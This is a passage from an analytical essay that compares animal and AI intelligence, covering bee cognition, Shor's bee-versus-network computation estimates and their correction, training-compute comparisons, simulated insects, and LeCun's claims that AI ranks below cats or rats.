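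Honeybees present the opposite problem for the ladder, because they succeed at tasks that seem too advanced for an insect. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a maze and choose the branch marked with the colour they had seen at the entrance. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns that they had never seen in training. They had apparently learned the relation "same", which applies to any pair of stimuli. Scarlett Howard and colleagues later reported that bees could learn to choose an image with one more or one fewer shape than a sample, depending on the sample's colour.

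Sceptics suggested that the bees in number experiments were responding to spatial frequency, roughly how fine the detail in an image is. An image with more shapes usually has more edges, so a bee could choose correctly without any sense of number. In a 2026 study, Howard, Mirko Zanon and others re-examined the images as a bee's eyes would receive them, and concluded that this objection fails and that bees are sensitive to number itself (Monash University, *Bees pass the maths test*). This answers one criticism, but sensitivity to number is still far short of human arithmetic.

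Given these results, anyone who wants to keep the ladder must either rank bees far higher than their small brains would suggest or accept that learning "same" was never a sign of a high level. In the second case, a small brain can learn it with few resources, and people ranked it high because they associate abstract relations with human thought.

### Alternatives to a ladder

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) rejects the search for a common scale. Macphail wanted to isolate an animal's intellect from the effects of its senses and body. Barton and Barrett think there is no separate intellect to isolate, because the brain has no clear boundary between perceiving and thinking. For example, visual signals reach regions throughout the primate cortex, including ones involved in memory and number. They conclude that brain size and neuron counts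 leave out much of what differs between animals. They also think it is unsurprising that humans rank highest, because researchers look for human abilities in other species.

Their argument is strongest against a single measure of intelligence. It is less convincing against comparisons on a specific task, since a raven and a chimpanzee can both get food out of a tube, even if they do it in different ways.

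A more moderate alternative is to give each species a profile of separate abilities. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) gives the example of *Heliconius* butterflies, which remember routes between scattered flowers. Their mushroom bodies, brain structures used for learning, have evolved to be much larger than those of related butterflies. They have better long-term visual memory than these relatives but are no better at learning smells. Someone who judged them only by the size of their mushroom bodies would wrongly infer a general improvement.

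Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein (2023) keep the idea of stages but define them by how information flows through a nervous system. In *Transitions in Cognitive Evolution*, they propose five kinds:

- Decentralised systems are nets with no central control, as in jellyfish.
- Centralised systems bring signals together in one place.
- Recurrent systems, such as insect brains, feed signals back to earlier points in the circuit.
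- Laminated systems combine many such loops in layers.
- Reflective systems can reorganise their own flow of information.

Each change makes new abilities possible but does not guarantee them, so two animals at the same stage can have very different abilities. Classifying animals this way avoids ranking them by human skills. Applied to AI, the same approach would classify a machine's design without determining how well the machine performs.

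The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo wanted scales that apply to both animals and machines. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he proposed rating a task's difficulty by how much computation it takes to find a simple solution, without reference to any species. A subject's ability is then the area under the curve of its success rate plotted against difficulty. A subject that solves every task up to difficulty 6 and none above that has an ability of 6. So does one that solves half the tasks at every level up to 12 and none above that.

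The two subjects in this example have the same score but very different strengths, so the whole curve is more informative than the area under it. The method also needs a separate curve for each ability. It is hard to apply to animals mainly because the simplest solution for a computer may not be simple for a creature with particular instincts and senses, as the elephants' trouble with the A-not-B task suggests.

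### What "rodent level" can still mean

None of these objections apply to a milestone defined by brain size. A machine can have as much computing power as a mouse's brain regardless of what the mouse uses that power for, although estimates of the brain's computing power have large errors. The objections also don't affect the argument that rodent-grade brains evolved at least twice, as long as "rodent-grade" refers to the number of neurons. The argument would be much weaker if the term referred to intelligence, because birds and mammals may use similar numbers of neurons for different things.

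"Rodent level" can also mean the typical score of rats or mice on a named set of tests. The tests have to suit both the animal and the machine, and the result applies only to the abilities the tests cover. A machine is clearly above a rat if it does at least as well on every test and better on some. If each is ahead on some tests, which ranks higher depends on how much weight each test gets.

Suppose a machine scores 90 per cent on number puzzles and 40 per cent on finding its way around obstacles, while a rat scores 50 and 95. With equal weights, the rat leads by 72.5 to 65. If number puzzles count for 70 per cent of the total, the machine leads by 75 to 63.5. The machine overtakes the rat when the puzzles' weight passes about 58 per cent, and nothing about the rat or the machine determines the right weight.

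This is a minor problem among primates, because genera that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the rest, so most reasonable weights rank them in a similar order. AI systems did not inherit a primate's brain or body, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to rise together in the same way. A machine that matches a monkey on one test may fail others that every monkey passes, so its score on that test is a poor guide to how far it is from human level.

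## Neural networks compared with animals of similar computing power

A single test can help check whether computing power predicts ability, though it cannot rank a machine among the animals. If computing power does predict ability, a neural network that uses as much computation as a bee's brain should do about as well as a bee at a task both can attempt.

Cotra relied on this idea in 2020 when she assumed that a transformative model would need roughly the computing power of a human brain. As evidence, she claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. She also used animals to limit how wrong her training estimates could be. She argued that if training a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude less computation than she thought, the models of 2020 should already have been as capable as primates or large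 birds.

### Bees and networks sorting pictures

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2021 post to check the bee claim, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* It compares bees with networks at few-shot image classification, which means sorting pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Shor chose this task mainly because researchers had tested both bees and networks on it, but also thought a transformative model would need this kind of quick learning. The choice of task matters a great deal. For example, a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer doing the same sum, but we can't infer from that how much a transformative model needs.

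The data on bees come from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004:

1. A bee entered a maze and flew past a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape.
2. It then saw four pictures, one from each category, and could get sugar water by landing on the one that matched the sample.
3. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits before the first test.
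4. In the hardest tests, the correct picture was a different one from the same category.

The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time in the hardest tests, where guessing would get 25 per cent. They did no better when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so Shor suspected that poor eyesight limited them more than poor learning did. Shor estimated that each picture had an effective resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels from where the bees made their choice. Some scores were much higher than the average. One bee was right on 29 of 34 visits (85 per cent) with a set of pictures it had never seen.

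Shor used the network from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). Its main part turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to separate the categories. The network trains on thousands of small sorting tasks so that these numbers are also useful for categories it has never seen. Given one 32-by-32-pixel picture from each of five new categories, it sorted further pictures with 72.8 per cent accuracy.

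Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four. Shor adjusted for this with a model in which a separate yes-or-no detector handles each category, and estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent on a five-way task. Under the simpler assumption that the bees knew the answer on some visits and guessed on the rest, a score of 60 per cent with four options corresponds to 57 per cent with five.

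The network therefore did much better than the bees, but Shor considered the two broadly comparable because the bees' pictures were probably harder to tell apart. The star-shaped and round flowers, for example, looked very similar. Shor had also deliberately picked the network closest to the bees, which had the lowest score on a public list. The best networks on the list scored about 90 per cent.

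### How much computation each one used

Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's method for the human brain, assuming that bee neurons work much like human ones:

1. A bee has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 signals a second and 10 FLOP per signal, they account for 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s.
2. It has about a million neurons. At 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s each to work out when to fire, they account for another 10<sup>10</sup>.
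3. The mushroom bodies, which Shor took to do most of the work in this task, contain about a third of the neurons. A third of the total is roughly 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s.
4. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per choice.

The five-second figure is a guess. The timing of the tests suggests that a whole visit took at most about 30 seconds, and making the choice took only part of that time.

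Lee and colleagues did not report how much computation their network used, so Shor estimated it from a related design, ResNet-18. Scaling down for fewer layers and smaller pictures gave 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP per picture. On these figures, the bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the network and did somewhat worse.

But Shor's figure for the network is about 50 times too low. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024) report in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* that a ResNet-12, the type that Lee and colleagues used, needs 525 million multiply-and-add steps for a picture of this size. The layer sizes that Lee and colleagues list give almost the same number. Each step counts as two FLOP, so the network needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. Shor's scaling fails mainly because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture sharply before most of its layers process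 it, while this ResNet-12 runs its first layers at full resolution. The ResNet-12 also has somewhat wider layers. According to *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022), a ResNet-12 of this width has slightly more adjustable numbers than a ResNet-18, despite having fewer layers.

This correction reduces the gap from 1,000 to about 20. Two further reasonable changes remove it. The bee may have had to look at five pictures (the sample and the four options), while Shor's figure for the network covers only one. The bee may also have needed only one second to choose.

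| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Bee (FLOP) | Network (FLOP) | Bee's use relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimates | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1,000 times |
| Corrected cost of the network | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 20 times |
| The network also processes five pictures | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 4 times |
| The bee takes one second | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | About equal |

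Even the last row is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, because it depends on Carlsmith's figures for how much computation a neuron does.

The ratio also depends on which network represents machines. Wibowo and colleagues replaced their ResNet-12 with a smaller network that needs 149 million multiply-and-add steps. On a related test, in which the network keeps learning new categories without forgetting old ones, average accuracy fell only from 68.6 to 66.5 per cent. Engineers can therefore make a network several times more efficient with little loss of accuracy, so the comparison cannot give a fixed ratio between brains and machines.

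### Objections to the bee comparison

A bee's brain does far more than sort pictures. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists many other demanding tasks that bees and other small-brained animals can learn, and Lee and colleagues' network can do none of them. Shor thought ignoring these abilities was probably the largest bias against the bee. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that correcting for this and similar problems would reduce the gap by a factor of 50, from 1,000 to 20.

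Shor replied that a similar comparison for humans gave some reassurance. Carlsmith had guessed that people use between 0.3 and 10 per cent of their visual cortex to classify images. If bees use equally small shares of their mushroom bodies, they would still be about ten times less efficient than the network. But this calculation uses the low figure for the network, and with the corrected figure, bees would be about five times more efficient.

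Shor may also have assumed too small a share of the brain by counting only the mushroom bodies. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts about 430,000 of a honeybee's 810,000 brain neurons in the optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes. A fair count should probably include at least part of these lobes, since the network's total covers all of its visual processing.

The training was also unequal. The bees had learned only to find an identical picture and extended this to categories without being taught, whereas the network had practised the same kind of task it was tested on. Shor accepted this and found the bees' learning more impressive than the network's. The bees still got sugar water for correct choices during the tests, so they could have learned something about the categories then, but Zhang and colleagues limited each test to about two visits per bee to prevent this.

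Evolution may have helped the bees enough to partly offset these disadvantages. Flowers matter to bees, so a bee might hatch with a brain already suited to recognising them. Shor doubted that this explained the result, because the bees did no better with flowers than with the other pictures, and the pictures showed their subjects from angles a bee would rarely see. These points count against inherited knowledge of flowers as the explanation, but they don't rule out more general help, such as a visual system that can already pick out edges and shapes. The network started with random numbers and had to learn these abilities from tens of thousands of pictures.

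The bees' scores might also understate how well they recognised the pictures. Shah suggested that a bee could recognise the right picture 90 per cent of the time but sometimes want to do something else. Macphail raised the same problem about comparing species, and nobody can rule out this explanation from the scores alone.

Shor concluded that the result gave some support to Cotra's approach, since the gap could have been far larger than 1,000. That is a lenient standard, and Shor had picked the task because both bees and networks could do it. Shor also tried the ratio in Cotra's forecasting model. If a transformative model needs 1,000 times less computing power than a human brain, the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor was too unsure of the ratio to recommend such a large change and suggested 2045. Shah, who reduced the ratio from 1,000 to 20, reached about the same date.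 If we instead start from the corrected ratio of 20 and apply Shah's factor of 50, the bee is slightly more efficient than the network, and the comparison gives no reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

### Counting the time spent learning

A reader of Shor's post objected that it compares only the computation needed to use a network, when most of the computation goes into training it. In 2022, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell proposed a measure that includes training. He ranked animals and networks by the total computation they use to learn, which is their computing power multiplied by the time they spend learning. By this measure, an animal and a network with similar totals should have roughly similar abilities.

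By this measure, Shor's bee and network are almost equal. A worker bee lives for about six weeks in summer, or 3.6 million seconds. Its mushroom bodies, at 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in that time. Lee and colleagues trained their network on 60 rounds of 1,000 practice tasks, with about 50 pictures per task. Training takes three times the usual computation per picture because it also adjusts the network's weights, so the total was about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The close match is partly luck, since either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the bee spent most of its life on other things.

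Besides comparing networks with whole animals, Cannell compared image-recognition networks with the visual cortex of primates, and language models with the language areas of the human brain. He thought vision takes about 10 per cent of the computation in most brains, and that other major abilities take similar shares. At Carlsmith's rate, a human brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first 32 years, so each ability would use about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

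ResNet-152 was about as good as people at naming the objects in photographs, but its developers used about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train it, one ten-thousandth of the visual cortex's total. The gap shrinks if we count only the 0.3 to 10 per cent of the visual cortex that Carlsmith thought people might use for this task, and only the first three years of life, by which time children can recognise most everyday objects. The total is then 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 3 to 100 times the network's. The totals are roughly comparable only after these two adjustments, which we might not have made if the totals had been comparable from the start.

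Cannell also argued that trained networks can predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. This is evidence that brains and networks solve the problem in similar ways, but not that they need the same amount of computation.

The pairing for language is closer. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, only 25 times the brain's total. But PaLM learned from far more language. Its training text contained hundreds of billions of words, while someone who hears 30,000 words a day for 32 years hears about 350 million. Multiplying computing power by time hides this difference. It also treats a small brain that learns for a long time as equal to a large brain that learns quickly. A tortoise that lives for 50 years is counted as having 25 times as much learning time as a mouse that lives for two, though no one expects old tortoises to match the intelligence of animals with much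 larger brains.

Some of Cannell's readers rejected the comparison with whole animals. One doubted that AI was yet as impressive as a raven or a bee. Another gave 60 per cent odds that an AI built to match an animal would beat it in at most three areas as broad as vision. Cannell answered that he was comparing general capability and, ultimately, economic value. He thought a faithful copy of even a honeybee's brain might come after human-level AI, because there is so little money in building one. This plausibly explains why nobody has built an artificial bee, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whenever a machine lacks an ability that an animal of the same rank has, he can say that nobody has tried to build that ability.

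### Simulated insects

Some researchers *have* tried to build parts of an insect. Their models show how much of the animal's computing power a particular skill requires.

*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a bumblebee recognises patterns as it flies past them. The model has one eye with 5,625 light sensors. Three layers of neurons reduce the sensors' signals to the activity of 50 cells, which send signals to a simplified mushroom body. The model first adjusted its connections by scanning 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes without reward. The researchers then used simulated rewards and punishments to teach it to tell patterns apart.

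The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it moved. It could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign only 60 to 63 per cent of the time when it scanned the whole pattern, but at least 96 per cent of the time when it scanned only the lower half, as real bees do. Its score fell to 70 per cent when it scanned at three times the normal speed and to 60 per cent when it stayed still. The model also learned to recognise a human face and, like real honeybees, failed when the face was upside down. With 36 cells in the last visual layer instead of 50, it could still tell faces apart better than chance, but with 16 it could manage only simpler patterns.

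People have often cited face recognition as a sign of how sophisticated bees are. In this simulation, fewer than 7,000 cells did all the visual processing that comes before the mushroom body, while a bee has nearly a million neurons. A network can therefore match a bee at this kind of task with far less computing power than the bee's whole brain has. This is one more reason to expect the machine to do better in comparisons like Shor's.

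But the model processes only shades of one colour and always makes the same five-step sideways scan. The researchers also chose which part of the pattern it scanned, whereas a real bee works out for itself where to look. The model failed on patterns that real bees can learn, in which the arrangement of lines across all four quarters matters. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need longer and more flexible scans, and some way to store what it had already scanned.

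Other researchers have started from an insect's complete wiring diagram, or connectome. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of an adult fruit fly to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and the connections between them. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly start feeding. It also reproduced part of the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

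The simulation covers almost the whole brain but only a small part of what the brain does. It has no body, does not learn, and leaves out the chemicals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or tired. Its neurons all follow the same simple rule, while real ones differ. Researchers lack the knowledge of how real neurons behave, rather than the computing power, to make a more complete artificial fly. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 200,000 neurons in a fruit fly, twice the figure many writers use. Even with that many, at Shor's rate of 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, running them all would take only about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can easily provide.

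Engineers who want a useful robot can ignore most of these details and copy only an insect's strategy. Ants and bees find their way home partly by tracking how far they have travelled in each direction and partly by comparing what they see with remembered views. In 2024, Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used a similar method on a 56-gram drone. On the way out, the drone stored a few highly compressed pictures of its surroundings. On the way back, it estimated its own movement to get near where it had taken each picture, then used the picture to correct its position. It could retrace routes of up to 100 metres, using less than 20 bytes of memory per metre.

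Moravec expected a robot with an insect's computing power to follow a few landmarks and get lost if they changed. The drone does better than that, but it reproduces only one of an insect's skills. An insect uses the same brain to look for food, learn which flowers are worth visiting and escape from predators, none of which the drone can do. Fortune (2022) profiled Opteran, one of the companies trying to sell this approach, whose co-founder James Marshall also worked on the bumblebee model. Marshall argues that AI developers have learned too little from biological brains. Insects are good evidence for this in navigation, because they do it with tiny brains while robots often need heavy computers or a wireless link.

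## Whether current AI is below a cat or a rat

Some researchers think AI as a whole still ranks below ordinary mammals. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He has argued for years that AI is less intelligent than a cat, and more recently that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat.

"Below a cat" could mean that AI is worse at physical tasks, that it learns more slowly, or that it lacks a mechanism it needs to catch up. There is good evidence that AI is worse at physical tasks, although very few tests have compared it with real mammals. Whether it learns more slowly depends on what we count as learning. The evidence for a missing mechanism is the weakest.

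### LeCun's claim from 2023 to 2026

Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought even dogs and cats were smarter than AI trained on text. In his main example, quoted by Citi Newsroom, an AI could pass the US bar exam but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes.

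Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that Yann LeCun said in an October 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and the capacity to plan, and that AI had none of these. Currin (2024) reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that he told an audience at Columbia University the same month that existing systems understood the world less well than a house cat.

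In March 2024, LeCun thought language models were bad even at some purely intellectual tasks. In slides for a Harvard lecture that month, he wrote that they were good for drafting text and helping with code, but not for reasoning, planning or mathematics (LeCun, 2024). Two years later he no longer listed mathematics as a weakness. In *World Models*, his slides for a lecture at Brown University, he asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table (LeCun, 2026).

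LeCun's comparison with animals has also become narrower. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, he said that current AI does not come close to animals, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". A few months later, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he told BBC News that we have no robots "nearly as good at understanding the physical world as a rat". SigmaLive's *The future of AI* reprinted the BBC article, and Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) also reported the interview. At the same conference, he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

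The rat remark is bolder than the 2023 claim, because a rat has about 200 million neurons and a cat about 1.2 billion. But it is also more limited, because LeCun was ranking robots by how well they understood the physical world, whereas in 2023 he was ranking chatbots by how smart they were. He has a financial interest in the question, since he left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to develop an alternative to language models.

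### What AI can do that no animal can

The claim that current AI is below a cat is plainly false if it means worse at everything. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Two months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

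These results are consistent with what LeCun now says. He told the BBC that language models do well at coding and mathematics because the problems are well defined and predictable. He similarly said in Seoul in October 2026 that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026).

Paid work is harder to explain in this way. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

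A freelancer has to interpret a client's brief, break the job into parts and do them in a sensible order. An agent that meets a professional standard on four in ten such projects must be able to plan in some sense, so LeCun's claim about planning is defensible only if he means planning physical actions.

### Physical tasks in simulation

LeCun's usual examples of physical tasks don't compare AI with cats. No cat can load a dishwasher or learn to drive, so a machine that fails at both is below a child but not necessarily below a cat. When he does discuss cats, he says that they can plan very complex actions, as he did at a Paris summit in 2025, where he also said that nobody could reproduce even the intelligence of a cat or a rat. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* gives moving along window ledges and pouncing on prey as examples of such actions.

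Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed a more direct comparison in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They adapted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. An artificial animal passes their "embodied Turing test" if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system at the time was close to passing.

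The test is a good measure of how well researchers can reproduce an animal, but a poor way to decide whether a machine is below one. A robot that built better dams than a beaver would fail the beaver's test, as would a cat, because its behaviour would distinguish it from a beaver.

In 2019, Matthew Crosby and colleagues organised the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to find food in a simulated arena. They adapted its 900 tests from experiments on animals. Some tests required agents to take a detour to the food, remember where it had gone out of sight, or work out where it must be by ruling out other places. Entrants knew which objects could appear in the arena but hadn't seen the tests, so their agents had to cope with unfamiliar situations. Even the best agents passed fewer than half of the tests.

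Testing in simulation removes the problem of building a body, so an agent's failure to find hidden food in the arena can't be due to a clumsy hand or a weak battery. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AI agents on a selection of the tests. Children and agents did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly when they had to use tools. The children did much better on detours, on hidden objects and on finding food by elimination.

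Those agents learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of language. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models that could also process images into the same arena. The models received images from the agent's point of view and gave it commands to move or turn. They completed some of the tests without special training, but children still did better.

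This is useful evidence that AI's weakness in the physical world is not only due to poor robot hardware. But the animals whose abilities inspired the tests never took them in the arena, so although AI scored below young children, the scores don't show how it compares with cats or rats. The language models tested are also two years old. Physical skills may improve more slowly than mathematics, but FrontierMath scores rose from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, so we can't assume that a 2026 model would do as badly as a 2024 one.

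*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which real mice and AI agents learn the same task, running towards a visual target in a virtual landscape. The organisers then change how the scene looks, for example by adding fog. Entrants can train their agents on the fog, but they don't see the other changes in advance. The organisers chose this task because mice keep performing well when the view gets worse, even with very little practice, while AI agents often fail when a scene differs from their training. The organisers also recorded more than 19,000 neurons in the mice's visual cortex, so that entrants can check whether an agent processes the scene in a similar way.

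This comparison is the fairest of them because the mouse and the machine get the same pictures and have the same goal, but it tests only one ability.

### Robots in homes and on hills

Robots have recently become much better at household work, including the tasks in LeCun's examples. In April 2025 a robot from the American company Physical Intelligence put away dishes and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not used in its training. The company found that robots trained in more places did better in new ones, and that a robot trained in about 100 places did nearly as well as one trained in the test home. A later version folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human control.

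LeCun can reply that these robots practised the tasks extensively, while a ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher the first time. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, made a similar point in August 2026, calling robots' limited ability to generalise the biggest bottleneck, as 文汇报 reported in *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). The BBC's article also described training humanoid robots to iron or stack dishes safely as difficult and costly.

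Rough ground is less of a problem. In 2022, a four-legged robot that Takahiro Miki and colleagues had trained in simulation completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers. Driving is somewhere in between. LeCun often asks where his "Level 5" car is, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. LeCun said in 2024 that self-driving cars then relied on methods that "cheat".

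No robot has anything like a rat's range of skills. A rat can climb, swim, dig, squeeze through gaps, find food by smell and build a nest, all in a building it has never been in before. LeCun is right if "below a rat" means that a rat can do far more kinds of things in an unfamiliar physical environment.

Some of the rat's advantage comes from its body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton writes that the mechanics of an animal's body make it much easier for the nervous system to control. Flexible joints and soft feet can absorb a bad landing before the brain has to respond. Robots mostly have stiffer limbs and a much poorer sense of touch. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that even lifting a coffee mug is harder than predicting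 the next word, because the robot has to deal with the shapes of things, the movement of its hand and the contact between hand and mug. When a robot drops the mug, we can't tell which of these went wrong, or whether a rat's brain connected to the same hand would have done better.

### Speed of learning

Mice can learn some physical tasks very fast. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg and colleagues let mice explore a dark maze that forked six times on the way in, giving 64 end points, only one of which had water. A mouse choosing at random at each fork would reach the water one time in 64. After finding it only about ten times, mice could run to it through a long series of correct turns.

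Mice learned the maze about a thousand times as fast as they learn a standard laboratory task in which they choose between two options. So the same species can look brilliant or very slow depending on the test. Mice evolved to live in burrows, which resemble a maze but not a choice between two signals on a screen.

Machines vary just as widely in how fast they learn. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind trained a program to play Atari video games, which needed about 38 days of play for each game. By 2021 another program, EfficientZero, matched human testers on a typical game after two hours of play, roughly 450 times less. Video games are much simpler than the physical world, but the improvement shows that the earlier program learned slowly partly because of its method.

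LeCun's comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also leaves out most of the teenager's training. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 hours of experience by the age of 17, and has spent nearly all of it watching objects move. The driving lessons add 0.02 per cent to that. LeCun would accept this, because he thinks earlier experience gives people a model of the world that makes new skills easy to learn. The teenager should therefore be compared with a machine that has also had long general training, counting only the extra practice the machine needs to learn to drive.

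He has tried to compare the total amount of data as well:

1. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or parts of words), at three bytes each. This comes to about 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
3. The child's two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second.
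4. The child has therefore received about 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes.

LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the language model, and that we will never reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. But the same calculation gives the opposite result for a rat. A rat has roughly 100,000 fibres in each optic nerve and is an adult after about two months. If it is awake for 12 hours a day, it receives about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes through its eyes by then, less than a hundredth of what the language model gets from text. Smell and touch would increase the figure, but probably not a hundredfold.

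The rat's advantage therefore can't come from the quantity of data. The rat may learn more from each byte, benefit from data that come from its own movements, or need to learn less because evolution has already shaped its brain. The last possibility matters a great deal for the claim that AI learns slowly. In its lifetime, a rat learns physical skills from far less experience than any robot, but that comparison leaves out hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which could also be counted as training.

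Language models can also learn quickly in a limited way. If a user describes an invented game and gives two or three examples, a model can often play it at once. But while a mouse that has learned a maze still remembers it the next day, a model normally does not retain the game after the conversation ends, unless the system saves notes for it to read later.

### Whether AI lacks a necessary mechanism

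LeCun attributes all of this to language models' lack of a proper world model, by which he means a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An animal or machine with such a model can imagine different actions and search for a sequence that leads to its goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions.

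LeCun thinks the problem comes from how language models learn. They predict the next word, which is manageable because the number of words is limited and the model can give each one a probability. There is no practical way to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on its tip. Even a toddler knows that the pen will fall once it is released, but nobody can know in which direction. A system that tries to predict every detail wastes effort on predicting the direction. His alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), learns a simplified description of the scene that leaves out what it can't predict, then makes its predictions using that description.

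This account reasonably explains why video is harder than text. It is much less clear that AI remains below a cat because it lacks a world model, since some AI systems already have one and are still not close to a cat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s. EfficientZero plans its moves with a model that it learns from play. Google's Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by predicting future scenarios. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team built on his principles, learned from a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere in new surroundings 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

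LeCun can answer that they are early versions. Russell points out that they would still need to plan at many levels. A person planning a holiday does this, from booking a flight down to moving a finger, without working out 800 million muscle movements in advance. LeCun agrees and includes this kind of planning in his designs. But if a world model must be good enough and work at enough levels to produce a cat's abilities, then the claim that AI lacks the mechanism is hard to distinguish from the claim that AI isn't good enough yet.

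LeCun's earlier argument about mechanisms is another reason for caution. In his 2024 slides, he said that language models do not really reason and that they perform a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. Developers got round this limit by having models write out long chains of working before they answer, so that harder problems get more steps. LeCun told Manyika that systems that produce many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure language models, and that they use a very primitive kind of search. He may be right, but developers can then overcome a weakness of pure language models by adding something to them.

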